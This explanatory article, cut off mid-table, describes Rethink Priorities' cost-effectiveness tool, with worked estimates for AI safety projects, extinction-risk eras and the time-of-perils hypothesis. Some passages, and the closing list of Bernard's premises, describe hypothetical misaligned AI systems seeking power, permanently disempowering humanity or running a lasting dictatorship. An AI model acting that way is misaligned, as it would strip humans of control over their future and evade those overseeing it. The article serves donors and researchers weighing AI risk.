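# Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model and its AI-risk scenarios

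## What the model compares and why it was built

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) is a web tool that estimates how much good a charitable project does per dollar. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and charities, released it in November 2023. It covers three fields that donors usually judge by separate standards: global health and development, animal welfare, and the reduction of existential risk, including the risk from AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones. A user picks a project, such as cash transfers to poor households, a campaign to get hens out of cages, or AI safety research. The user then sets the assumptions behind it and gets a range of results in a common unit.

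Much of Rethink Priorities' audience belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. In January 2023 the organisation launched a Worldview Investigations Team under Bob Fischer, a senior research manager. The team grew out of earlier work on whether invertebrates are sentient and how much welfare different species can experience. The organisation's recruitment post, *Worldview Investigations Team*, describes how the team works. It starts from a choice that a funder faces, finds the philosophical dispute behind it, and turns that dispute into something that can be modelled.

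### The research series behind the model

The CCM came out of Rethink Priorities' 2023 series "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (CURVE). The series set out to examine two common beliefs, that donors should set priorities by maximizing expected value and that anyone who does so will put existential-risk work above everything else. It aimed to consider alternatives to maximizing expected value and to test whether maximizing it robustly favors existential-risk work.

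Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes of an action, each weighted by its probability. Rethink Priorities illustrates it with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 points to the student, and studying raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80% but takes away leisure worth 10 points. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for not studying.

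The student has a fair idea of both the odds and the stakes. Donors to AI safety have much less to go on, and maximizing expected value gives odd results when the stakes are huge. Halving the probability of an outcome and doubling its value leaves the expected value unchanged, so a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outrank a near-certain modest one. In the extreme, following the rule would mean handing your wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough magical reward tomorrow. There are serious philosophical arguments for the rule, however, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where the series appeared, pointed out that the alternatives have awkward results too. A risk-averse rule can select an option that is stochastically dominated, which means that another option offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching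 some. The team replied that it mainly wanted to explore what the alternatives imply and had not tried to defend them at length.

One alternative in the series is contractualism, the moral theory that our actions must be justifiable to each person they affect. The others are forms of risk aversion. Clatterbuck (2024) described them in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the series, as aversion to the worst outcomes, to making no difference or doing harm, and to bets with poorly known odds. People with these attitudes can disagree about a project even when they accept the same expected value for it. For example, a donor who hates to waste money wants to know how likely the project is to achieve nothing, which can't be read from its expected value alone.

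Other posts in the series examined how strong the case for existential-risk work is if one counts only the next few generations, or doubts that the present is an unusually dangerous period that humanity will leave behind. Rethink Priorities found that such work has the highest expected value under some sets of assumptions but not others. The CCM, the ninth of ten posts, let readers enter their own assumptions. In the tenth, the organisation's co-CEOs explained how they handle risk and uncertainty, according to Rethink Priorities' *Publications*.

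### Units, simulation and two kinds of risk

The CCM's results are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. If a project averts 5 DALYs per $1,000, the next $1,000 it receives does as much good as giving someone five more years of full health.

Health economists more often quote the cost of averting one DALY than the number of DALYs averted per $1,000, and the first version of the tool showed both figures. Cost per DALY works badly for projects that usually fail. If a project averts 100 DALYs per $1,000 in one case out of a hundred and nothing in the other ninety-nine, its average is 1 DALY per $1,000. But the cost per DALY is infinite in those ninety-nine cases, so the costs have no sensible average. Showing both figures also confused people on the team, and the tool displayed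 a median number of DALYs as a median cost in dollars, apparently because of a labelling error. Rethink Priorities said it would drop the cost figure.

The results come from Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times and calculates the outcome each time. The first version of the CCM drew 150,000 samples and randomly determined in each one whether the project worked. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the CCM gives a zero in about 30% of the samples and the full value in the rest. Taking 30% off every result would produce the same average, but it wouldn't show a risk-averse donor how often the money does nothing.

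A commenter asked why the team used simulation, since one can often calculate the distribution of a product of a few random variables directly. The team answered that simulation puts fewer limits on how a model can grow. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the CCM under contract, gave the more mundane reason that good numerical integration is hard to program and the team didn't have the capacity. Dickens later wrote such code in spare time but had not tried to run the CCM on it. The choice matters little for health projects but a good deal for existential-risk projects with a long future, where 150,000 samples are far too few for a stable average.

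Anyone using the tool for AI also has to distinguish extinction risk from existential risk. Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out in a given period, for example because an engineered virus kills everyone. Existential risk is the probability of either extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever. The CCM's text mixes the two terms, and several commenters complained. The team replied that the model covers extinction and catastrophes that fall short of it, but no other outcomes as bad as extinction.

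The CCM's focus on extinction leaves out much of the risk from AI. One commenter on the EA Forum thought that most existential risk does not involve extinction and instead concerns who or what ends up controlling the world's resources. On that view, the CCM misses most of what AI safety work is for. A published probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" would overstate the risk the model represents unless the user first works out how much of it is extinction.

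### Where the numbers come from

The CCM has two modules. The first evaluates direct projects and contains a separate sub-model for each of the three fields. The second evaluates research that might improve direct projects.

The health sub-model mostly reuses cost-effectiveness estimates from outside sources such as GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Rethink Priorities put a range around each estimate to express its own uncertainty, and the tool draws values from that range. These figures are the benchmark for the other two fields, so errors in them affect every comparison. A commenter found an error in the entry for direct cash transfers, which the CCM put at 2 DALYs per $1,000, while the team's own earlier reading of GiveWell's figures implied 1.2. The team replied that the health values were somewhat dated and accurate only to roughly an order of magnitude. If so, when an AI project beats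 a health charity by a factor of two or three in the model, that is weak evidence that the project is more cost-effective.

Another reader noticed that the health ranges leave out long-run effects, such as the growth that cash transfers may cause in a local economy, while the existential-risk sub-model counts benefits over as much as a thousand years by default. Rethink Priorities said it had counted the kind of value people traditionally credit to each type of project. It said including side effects would add noise and make the results depend heavily on which ones the team chose.

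The animal sub-model starts from the size of a farmed population, the share of it that a campaign will reach, the improvement in welfare, how long the improvement lasts, and the cost. It converts animal suffering into human DALYs by discounting for the probability that the species is sentient and for its welfare range, an estimate of how intense its pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's. To use invented numbers, suppose a campaign averts 1,000 years of severe suffering in a species with a 50% chance of sentience and a welfare range one tenth of a human's. The expected benefit is about 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 human-equivalent years. The default values follow the organisation's earlier Moral Weight Project, a systematic attempt to compare capacities for welfare across species, and users who think they favour animals too much can lower them.

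Some of these inputs are hard for an outsider to judge. For the chicken campaign, the tool gave a single range of 160 to 3,600 years of suffering averted per dollar, before discounting for sentience or welfare range. A commenter objected that this hid all the interesting steps, and the team said it had wanted to use existing research that didn't fit the model's own parameters. Another user questioned the default duration of suffering in the shrimp-slaughter project, which was a tiny fraction of an hour. The team had made an error converting years to hours, and the corrected range is half a minute to 37 minutes.

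The CCM's existential-risk sub-model simulates whether a catastrophe happens, whether the project prevents or causes it, and how many years of human life depend on the outcome. Rethink Priorities put more work into this sub-model than into the other two because the considerations are more complex and fewer people had explored them.

The research module covers only health and animal welfare. A study is valuable if it finds a better use for money and a funder then acts on it. Commenters discussed an example in which the cost of averting a DALY falls from $50 to $48 and the funder follows the result 80% of the time. Suppose that funder controls $10 million and the study has a 20% chance of finding the improvement. Moving the money would avert about 8,300 more DALYs, so the expected gain is about 1,300 after multiplying by 0.2 and 0.8. The module then subtracts what the research budget could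 have done if spent directly. At $50 per DALY, a $50,000 study forgoes 1,000 DALYs, so it is barely better than spending the money directly, and a $100,000 study would be worse. AI safety research does not fit in this module, so a user has to enter it as a direct project that lowers extinction risk.

### What users can change and what the tool is for

Users can replace most of the defaults. For many inputs, they can choose the type of probability distribution, its bounds and a confidence interval. They can also set yearly extinction risks for different future periods and change the last year the model counts, which is 3023 by default. The tool has a few settings for risk aversion. It stores a user's settings in the web address, so people can share exact scenarios. Rethink Priorities published the code, but users can't change the model's structure through the web page. The CCM draws almost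 every input independently of the others, and it can't assess projects that work differently from those it includes, such as campaigns for vegetarianism or efforts to improve how institutions make decisions.

Eight people designed and programmed the tool: Derek Shiller, Dickens, Peter Wildeford, Laura Duffy, Marcus Davis, Chase Carter, Agustín Covarrubias and Bernardo Baron. Shiller also wrote the accompanying overview, and he and Fischer demonstrated the tool to donors at an online workshop on Giving Tuesday, 28 November 2023. Norman and Thunberg advertised the workshop as a chance for people to find out what their own views imply about different causes.

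The CCM's stated goal was to show how choices about inputs lead to uncertainty about results, and the team never offered it as a way to settle which cause is best. "The CCM can influence what we believe even if it shouldn't decide it," Rethink Priorities wrote. Clatterbuck spoke of "structuring ignorance", and hoped the tool would start conversations about which assumptions most need examining. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence*, which presents two later tools for building portfolios of donations, explains that the CCM can rank options but was never intended to divide a budget among them.

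The default settings are in tension with this modesty. The team first planned to supply fairly authoritative numbers, but could not agree on them and decided to disclaim the defaults instead. One commenter objected that many users would adopt the defaults anyway, including some of the people Rethink Priorities most wanted to influence. The team called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults to represent different views. The objection seems to me only partly right for health and animal projects, where the defaults at least draw on prior research. It seems stronger for AI projects, where the team itself advised putting very little trust in the defaults.

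### The CCM in 2026

Rethink Priorities' website still has an overview of the CCM with a link to the tool, but the tool may no longer run or be maintained. The organisation's recent work has gone into a successor model, which it says builds partly on the CURVE series. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched two projects that use the newer model: the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and distributes them across the three fields, and Donor Compass, a quiz that suggests how to divide money based on the user's beliefs.

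The newer model evaluates grantmaking funds, including one devoted to AI safety, rather than individual projects as the CCM does. After combining several moral outlooks and attitudes to risk, it also recommends how to divide a budget, which the CCM avoided doing. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a log of corrections and improvements that covers the fund and the quiz. Anyone who quotes a CCM figure now should give the settings and date of the run, and should not present the figure as Rethink Priorities' current estimate.

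## How the model values an AI safety project, step by step

The CCM's existential-risk sub-model compares a future in which donors fund a project with one in which they don't. If humanity would die out without the project but survives with it, the sub-model credits the project with every year of human life from then until the cutoff year. If the project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, the sub-model subtracts those years. The tool averages the results over all its simulations and divides by the cost.

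In most simulations, the two futures are the same. There may be no disaster in the coming decades, or the project may fail to stop one. Rethink Priorities counts both cases as no benefit. One user ran the default "AI misalignment megaproject", a template for an effort costing billions of dollars, and found no effect in more than 99.6% of the simulations.

That user was surprised because they expected a project on nearly the scale of the Manhattan Project to have some effect in more than a tenth of possible worlds. But a project can change the odds in every world and still show no effect in most simulations. Suppose it is certain to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Humanity survives either way in 90% of cases and dies out either way in 9%, so the project changes the outcome in only 1%.

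Another commenter argued that a project's true effect is never exactly zero. Shiller replied for Rethink Priorities that a zero means the project averted no disaster, even if it changed the probability of one. Shiller also said that including minor side effects, such as paying people's salaries, would add noise without meaningfully changing the results.

### The inputs

The defaults below come from users' comments and notes after the November 2023 release, and they don't all agree. One user recorded a cost of $8–28 billion for the megaproject, while the commenter NunoSempere gave $8–20 billion. Two users' results for the megaproject also differed about tenfold, which suggests that the defaults or the settings had changed between their runs. The numbers shown in the tool are therefore more reliable than those in old comments.

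Cost is the simplest input. If a project costs twice as much and achieves the same thing, it averts half as many DALYs per $1,000.

The model then accounts for the chance that the project affects the risk at all. In the notes that put the megaproject's cost at $8–28 billion, it had a 97.3% chance of no effect and a 2.7% chance of some effect. If it did have an effect, it had a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of backfiring by raising it. Overall, that gives a 1.9% chance of a good effect and a 0.8% chance of a backfire. A commenter asked why the tool put ranges around probabilities when they all combine into a single probability in the end. The team agreed that they do, but thought that people may find separate probabilities easier to judge than their combination.

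AI safety work could backfire in several ways. For example, Clatterbuck said that a pause in AI development might let malicious developers get ahead. Governance work and evaluations of AI systems looked fairly safe to Clatterbuck, while building new agentic capabilities looked bad under many kinds of risk aversion. Clatterbuck presented these judgments as speculative in the talk, but they are a reason to set the chance of backfire separately for each AI project. The default of 30% is unlikely to suit both an evaluation team and a campaign for a pause.

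A backfire can be smaller than a success. According to the same user's notes, the megaproject's default harm was 30% as large as its benefit. One commenter wanted to give the harm a differently shaped probability distribution. Shiller agreed that this would be more realistic but doubted that it would matter much, because each simulation only records whether the project changed the outcome.

The team thought a possible link between backfires and the size of the future was a bigger problem. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, the average value of existential-risk work could be massively negative. The CCM draws the two inputs independently, so its results don't reflect this possibility.

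The size of the change in risk is the easiest input to misread, because it could be absolute or proportional. For the small-scale AI misalignment project, the tool's text described a cut in "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055", or 0.01 to 0.55 basis points. But Rethink Priorities also wrote that it measured effectiveness by the proportional reduction in yearly risk. A commenter quoted a range of 0.001 to 0.05 for another, unnamed project. An absolute cut of 0.05 is five percentage points, ten times the half point that a proportional cut of 0.05 would take off a total risk of 10%, so the user has to find out which kind of number the tool expects.

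The user also sets how many years the effect lasts. The team assumed that a project may change the risk for a few decades but not permanently. The CCM doesn't allow for a project that lowers risk now but raises it later, which Shiller acknowledged a pause could do.

The CCM also counts deaths from disasters that kill many people but not everyone. To use invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe kills 800 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 32 billion years of life. Extinction would mean a loss of 8 trillion years if 8 billion people would otherwise have been alive throughout the next thousand years. For the two benefits to be equal, a project would have to be 250 times as likely to prevent the smaller catastrophe as to prevent extinction.

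For the default projects on natural disasters and pandemics, much of the value over the next thousand years came from preventing relatively small disasters. One user couldn't get the estimate for a small pandemic project above about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, even with a future of 100 million years and settlers moving through space at 90% of the speed of light. The team said the simulations probably contained smaller catastrophes but no extinctions, so the long future didn't affect the estimate.

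The last inputs are the size of the future population and the cutoff year. Up to the default cutoff of 3023, Earth's capacity limits the population. A much later cutoff adds settings for space settlement. The CCM counts a year of future life as equal in welfare to a year of life today. One commenter thought a thousand years was extremely short for people who care about the long-term future and several times too long for a common-sense case that doesn't depend on it. The team had been divided over this default and chose it as a compromise.

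### A hand calculation

The following is a simplified hand calculation and leaves out much of what the CCM does. Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion and has a 2.7% chance of any effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net reduction in risk is

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.01 = 0.000108,

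or 1.08 basis points. If extinction would cost 8 billion people × 1,000 years = 8 trillion years of life, the project saves 864 million years on average. There are 10 million lots of $1,000 in $10 billion, so the result is about 86 DALYs per $1,000.

The possibility of backfiring greatly lowers the project's estimated value. If the 30% of cases that backfire had no effect instead, the project would avert about 151 DALYs per $1,000. In 150,000 simulations, the project would change the outcome in only about 40, preventing extinction in about 28 and causing it in about 12.

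The calculation leaves out smaller catastrophes. It also assumes that humanity is certain to survive the full thousand years if it escapes this danger, whereas the CCM lets users assign extinction risks to later periods, which lowers the value. The result is proportional to the number of years counted, so a 100-year cutoff would give 8.6 DALYs per $1,000.

The table shows what happens when the probabilities or the size of the harm change. Everything else stays the same, including the benefit of one percentage point.

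| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Harm compared with benefit | Net reduction in risk | DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 70% | Equal | 1.08 basis points | 86 |
| 2.7% | 70% | 30% as large | 1.65 basis points | 132 |
| 2.7% | 50% | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | Equal | 1 basis point | 80 |
| 20% | 55% | Equal | 2 basis points | 160 |

The probabilities in the bottom row come from a scenario by Duffy that Clatterbuck described as favorable to existential-risk work. Duffy, however, assumed that the harm would be smaller than the benefit. If the harm is as large as the benefit, a project that is more than seven times as likely to have an effect is worth less than twice as much, because so many of its effects are bad.

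### The 0.6% estimate for the megaproject

NunoSempere's estimate of the megaproject's effect is much higher than the hand calculation. NunoSempere reported a 3% chance of success and "a bunch of multipliers", and arrived at a reduction in existential risk of about 0.6% over the next century. Another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed out that the 3% was really a 2.7% chance of any effect, and that the chance of a good effect was only 1.9%. NunoSempere's calculation also left out backfires.

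Even without backfires, NunoSempere's 0.6% is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. If it means 0.6 percentage points, and the project has a 1.9% chance of a good effect, then a success must lower the risk by about 32 percentage points. The largest reduction in the quoted ranges is five percentage points. With a 1.9% chance of success, that gives an average reduction of about 0.09 percentage points, less than a sixth of the 0.6.

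Researchers' estimates are lower still. According to Clatterbuck, people who study existential risk typically estimate in surveys that an effective project lowers it by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The hand calculation assumes that a successful $10 billion project lowers risk by 100 basis points, or 10 per $1 billion, which is the top of that range. A reduction of 32 percentage points for $8–20 billion would be 160 to 400 basis points per $1 billion.

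The 0.6% might instead be a share of the existing risk. In that case, a project with a 3% chance of success removes a fifth of the risk if it succeeds. If the existing risk is 10%, success lowers it by two percentage points, which fits the quoted range. The average reduction is then 0.06 percentage points (6 basis points), a tenth of what the figure appears to mean. This reading seems more plausible, so the comment doesn't justify entering 0.6 percentage points into the CCM.

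### Disputes over the AI inputs

NunoSempere thought the defaults were too pessimistic and that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. Shiller answered that the team was "somewhat bearish" about what money can do by itself. Extra money won't make the difference if the technical problem of aligning AI is too hard to solve in time, or probably even if it is easy, because others will likely solve it anyway. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, people still have to adopt the solution, and Shiller thought the political obstacles to adoption were daunting. The funder's identity would also matter, since a billionaire with no connection to the field might have more trouble finding expertise and support than an insider or the federal government.

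Shiller conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, and that the defaults should perhaps combine a somewhat higher chance of an effect with a lower chance that the effect is good. Adjusting the defaults this way would not necessarily raise the megaproject's value. In the hand calculation, raising the chance of an effect to 10% and lowering the chance that it is good to 55% slightly reduces that value. Showing that $8 billion should achieve more would require an argument that the money is likely to do good, because a higher chance of some effect is not enough.

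NunoSempere also complained that the small-scale project's range of 0.000001 to 0.000055 had too many zeroes, but whether it does depends on the project's cost. If the project cost $10 million and were certain to succeed, the range would be equivalent to 1 to 55 basis points per $1 billion. Surveyed researchers give 0.1 to 10 for an effective project, so the top of the default range looks optimistic at that price.

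Another commenter noticed that the megaproject was more likely than the small-scale project to have no effect. The commenter expected a bigger project to be less likely to do nothing, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The team agreed and said it would probably update some of the templates soon. A megaproject could always spend a little of its money on the small project, so it should be at least as likely to have some effect. This is true even if "success" for the megaproject meant a much larger change in risk, which is one possible defense of the original defaults.

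The tool mixes extinction risk with existential risk, which affects the size input. Suppose a user believes that a project lowers existential risk from AI by one percentage point, and that half of this reduction is in the risk of takeovers that people would survive. The hand calculation should then use half a percentage point, which gives 43 DALYs per $1,000, and the benefit of making survivable takeovers less likely isn't counted anywhere.

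Ryan Greenblatt, the commenter who saw most existential risk as a matter of who controls the world's resources, put existential risk from all causes at perhaps 30%. He put the chance that nobody, human or AI, is left who could use the world's long-run resources at only about 0.1%. This is not an estimate of human extinction, because AI systems could kill everyone and still use those resources.

The CCM also omits permanent human dictatorship. Greenblatt guessed that a global dictatorship, if one arose, would have about a 5% chance of lasting more than 10 billion years. Vasco Grilo, who was arguing with him, guessed one in a million. This gap makes it hard to choose a default, but omitting the outcome has the same effect as setting its probability to zero.

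The omission can also make the model count a terrible result as a success. Clatterbuck warned that a long future in a very bad state, such as an AI dictatorship under which people are miserable, may be worse than extinction. The CCM assumes that future people fare as well as people do now, so it would give a project full credit for every year even if the project prevented extinction but left humanity under such a dictatorship.

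The last dispute is about whether the defaults should be trusted at all. The commenter calebp, who had warned that users would adopt them, also considered them far from the average view of people who had thought hard about these topics. He suggested that Rethink Priorities commission values from researchers who could explain them well. Another user asked for documents showing where each default came from. Shiller liked the idea and replied that the defaults were team members' best guesses, but that the process behind them "wasn't always principled or systematic".

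The default values for the AI projects are misleadingly precise. The 97.3% chance of no effect, for example, is a guess, and lowering it to 95% would nearly double the megaproject's value.

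## Setting future extinction risk and testing the time-of-perils assumption

The hand calculation for the megaproject left out later extinction risks. The CCM divides the future into "risk eras", and the user gives each era one constant annual risk of extinction. The higher the later risks, the less a project achieves by preventing extinction now, because something else is more likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

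Users commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the tool mention four default eras. The third ends after about a thousand years, which is also when the default cutoff year, 3023, falls, so setting a tiny risk for the fourth era without changing the cutoff should not affect the results.

### What a later cutoff adds

The settings for space settlement cover the speed of expansion, the density of stars and the population per star. The model assumes that settlers spread at the same constant speed in every direction, so they fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Doubling the years of expansion multiplies the number of settled stars by about eight.

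The total years of life grow faster still, roughly with the fourth power of time, so a civilisation that lasts twice as long contains about 16 times as many. This is why Rethink Priorities found that the speed of expansion and the time until extinction largely determine the value of existential-risk work, while the value of an individual life makes little difference.

People spread over thousands of star systems would presumably be harder to wipe out than people on one planet. The CCM doesn't link expansion speed to extinction risk, so a user who enters fast expansion may want to lower the risk in the last era by hand.

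### Choosing annual risks

Published estimates usually give the risk over a century or up to 2100, while the CCM uses an annual risk. If the total risk over n years is p, the annual risk is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). A 20% risk over a century becomes about 0.22% a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at roughly 10% over the next century, or 0.105% a year. If half of that risk is extinction, a user would enter about 0.05% a year. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, experienced forecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%, or about 0.013% and 0.08% a year. An era's risk covers every cause, so a user who starts from an estimate for AI alone has to add the other risks.

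All these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI. A newer review, ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, warns that extinction would require events that were historically very improbable or unprecedented, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain. It makes sense to run the CCM with several values for AI risk instead of replacing the default with another single value.

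For the later eras, humanity's survival so far gives some evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the natural extinction risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. But future technology could protect people from natural disasters or create new dangers, so the true risk in a later era could be well below or well above these limits.

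### A time of perils in numbers

Many people who work on AI risk believe we live in a time of perils, when extinction risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. A user can model this view by assigning a high risk to the first era or two and a very low risk to later ones.

Suppose the population stays constant. In one future, the annual extinction risk is 0.2% forever. In the other, it is 0.2% for 100 years and 0.001% afterwards. The table shows how many years humanity can expect to survive in each.

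| Annual extinction risk | Over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% forever | 432 | 500 |
| 0.2% for 100 years, then 0.001% | 824 | 82,000 |

The time-of-perils assumption matters mainly over long horizons. It multiplies the expected length of the future by less than two over a thousand years, but by more than 160 over a million years.

The megaproject's value changes in proportion. If the danger from AI comes first and the risks in the table apply afterwards, the hand-calculated value falls from 86 DALYs per $1,000 to 37 with permanent risk and 71 with a time of perils. With a million-year cutoff, these values become 43 and about 7,100. At the default cutoff, the choice between these two futures matters less than the disputed chance that the project backfires.

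Some people expect AI itself to end the perilous period. Rethink Priorities suggested that users who think an aligned superintelligence is likely within a century could set later risks very low and treat their project as a small boost to its arrival. But this setup assumes humanity gets either an aligned superintelligence or extinction.

### Why more danger can mean less value

Ord worked with Tom Adamczewski to build a simple model in which reducing the danger to humanity does not become more valuable as the danger grows, though it may seem natural that it would. The philosopher David Thorstad developed the model's implications.

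Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v, which does not depend on r. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A higher risk gives the project more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the project saves, and the two effects cancel.

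If the project lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk stays high in later centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% in every century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing risk are too high, partly because they ignore this background risk. Thorstad thinks a time of perils is the most plausible way to reconcile the belief that risk is very high with the belief that reducing it has astronomical value. Two arguments for a time of perils don't depend on AI. One is that space settlement will make humanity safer, and the other is that growing wealth will first raise risk and then lower it. Thorstad finds neither strong enough, which leaves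 the argument that AI will remove the other dangers.

### Twenty possible futures

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report in the same research series as the CCM, extends Ord's model to risks and values that change from year to year. If r₁ is the extinction risk in the first year and v₁ is the value of that year if humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

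(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

The model multiplies each year's value by the chance that humanity is still alive, then adds up the years. A project's value is this sum calculated with the project's lower risks, minus the sum without them.

In the report's worked example, humanity faces a one-in-five risk of extinction over the next century, or 0.2229% a year. The risk then falls to 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. A project halves the risk for the first five years. The expected future is about 5,116.5 years without the project and 5,145.2 with it, so the project is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. As a check, the project raises the chance of surviving the first five years from 98.9% to 99.4%, which makes reaching any later year about 0.56% more likely, and 0.56% of 5,116.5 is 28.6. If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year forever,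 the same project would be worth only about 2.5 years. The report's main text mistakenly calls the one-in-five risk a one-in-five chance of survival, but a footnote gives it correctly.

Muñoz Morán combined four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, fall after a time of perils, rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually towards a minimum. The value of each year can stay constant, grow in proportion to time, time squared or time cubed, or rise rapidly and then level out at a cap (logistic growth). The table shows the value of a project that cuts risk by 0.01% for five years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

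| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest value is about four hours and the largest is longer than recorded history. A time of perils makes the project about 18 times as valuable as constant risk does if value is constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. Entering both a time of perils and space settlement into the CCM therefore combines two assumptions that greatly magnify each other's effects.

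The 0.01% in the table is a share of the existing risk, so a risk of 0.2% a year would fall by 0.00002 percentage points. The report called the 0.01% reduction one basis point, which normally means an absolute change. Vasco Grilo pointed out the mistake in the comments on Rethink Priorities' shorter version of the report, and Muñoz Morán agreed to clarify the wording.

### Great filters and persistence

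Muñoz Morán calls dangerous periods "great filters", which a civilisation must survive to last a long time. The time-of-perils scenario has one filter. AI might be the first, and later ones could include hostile aliens or the need to escape a dying sun. In the table, a second filter lowers a project's value by a little under a fifth. This loss is modest compared with the other differences there because humanity will probably survive the second filter too. A CCM user could model two filters by alternating high and low risks across the four eras.

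A project's persistence, or how long its effect lasts, also matters. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán suspected that few projects would affect risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else would probably do something similar eventually.

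Making a project's effect last longer adds the most value per extra year when the effect is short. If risk and value are constant, extending the effect from one year to 50 makes the project 47 times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by less than half. In a time of perils, extending the effect from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the project's value, because most of the extra years come after the danger has passed.

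One commenter proposed benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets as exceptions to the 50-year guess. If disasters on different planets are at least partly independent, each new settlement makes it less likely that everyone dies. Muñoz Morán agreed that both could lower risk for a long time but doubted that any single project would do much to bring them about. On this view, the CCM's assumption that effects last a few decades seems reasonable for most AI grants, but it may badly undervalue a decisive project.

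All twenty futures have positive value in every year. The team has since proposed a broader framework that considers the future's quality as well as its length. In that framework, a project could lower extinction risk, improve the future if humanity survives, or both, and its effects on quality could persist or fade. Better institutions or a lasting concern for animals could then rival extinction prevention in value, even if they did nothing to help humanity survive.

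### Why the totals stay finite

In all twenty futures, the value of reducing risk stays finite even if the universe lasts forever. Under cubic growth, for example, the value of a year grows by a fraction of about 3/t in year t, which keeps shrinking, while the chance of surviving falls by a constant fraction each year. With an annual risk of 0.01%, the two rates are equal after about 30,000 years. From then on, each year adds less to the expected total than the one before, and the sum approaches a limit. The proof fails if the risk falls to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap.

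The limit is very sensitive to the lasting risk. If risk and value are both constant, making the risk ten times smaller makes the future about ten times as valuable. If value grows cubically instead, the same reduction makes the future about ten thousand times as valuable.

A commenter named Dan objected that the lasting risk in Rethink Priorities' default scenarios, 1 in 10,000 a year, was far too high. It leaves a chance of about 10^−43 of surviving another million years, which practically rules out a long-lived advanced civilisation. It also implies that a civilisation that has lasted two million years is no safer than it was at the start of its low-risk era. The default exceeds the 1-in-14,000 limit on natural risk, so it makes sense only if human-made dangers continue indefinitely.

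One suggested remedy was to treat the lasting risk as unknown and lower the estimate as humanity survives. If every possible level of risk per century is equally likely at the start, humanity has a one-in-two chance of dying out in the first century. If it survives, the chance is one in three in the second century, then one in four, and so on. The expected length of the future is then infinite, but only about 880 years of it fall within the first million years.

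Muñoz Morán welcomed the idea of a declining risk and said that users could enter a much smaller risk. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year means a 99% chance of surviving each century, and Muñoz Morán had no strong intuition about whether the true figure was higher or lower. Dan's objection seems right about the far future, but the default causes little error over a thousand years, because humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving that long at a constant risk of that size.

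### What the AI version of the time of perils requires

David Bernard, another member of the team, examined the AI version of the hypothesis in *Charting the precipice* (2023). In this version, aligned AI (AI that shares human aims) removes most other dangers and makes possible a huge and valuable future. Bernard listed 18 premises that the argument may need.

| Main claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. Advanced AI systems that can plan become feasible. 2. Developers have strong incentives to deploy them. 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. 4. Some misaligned systems enter use and seek power. 5. Some of them permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are substantial but don't kill everyone first. |
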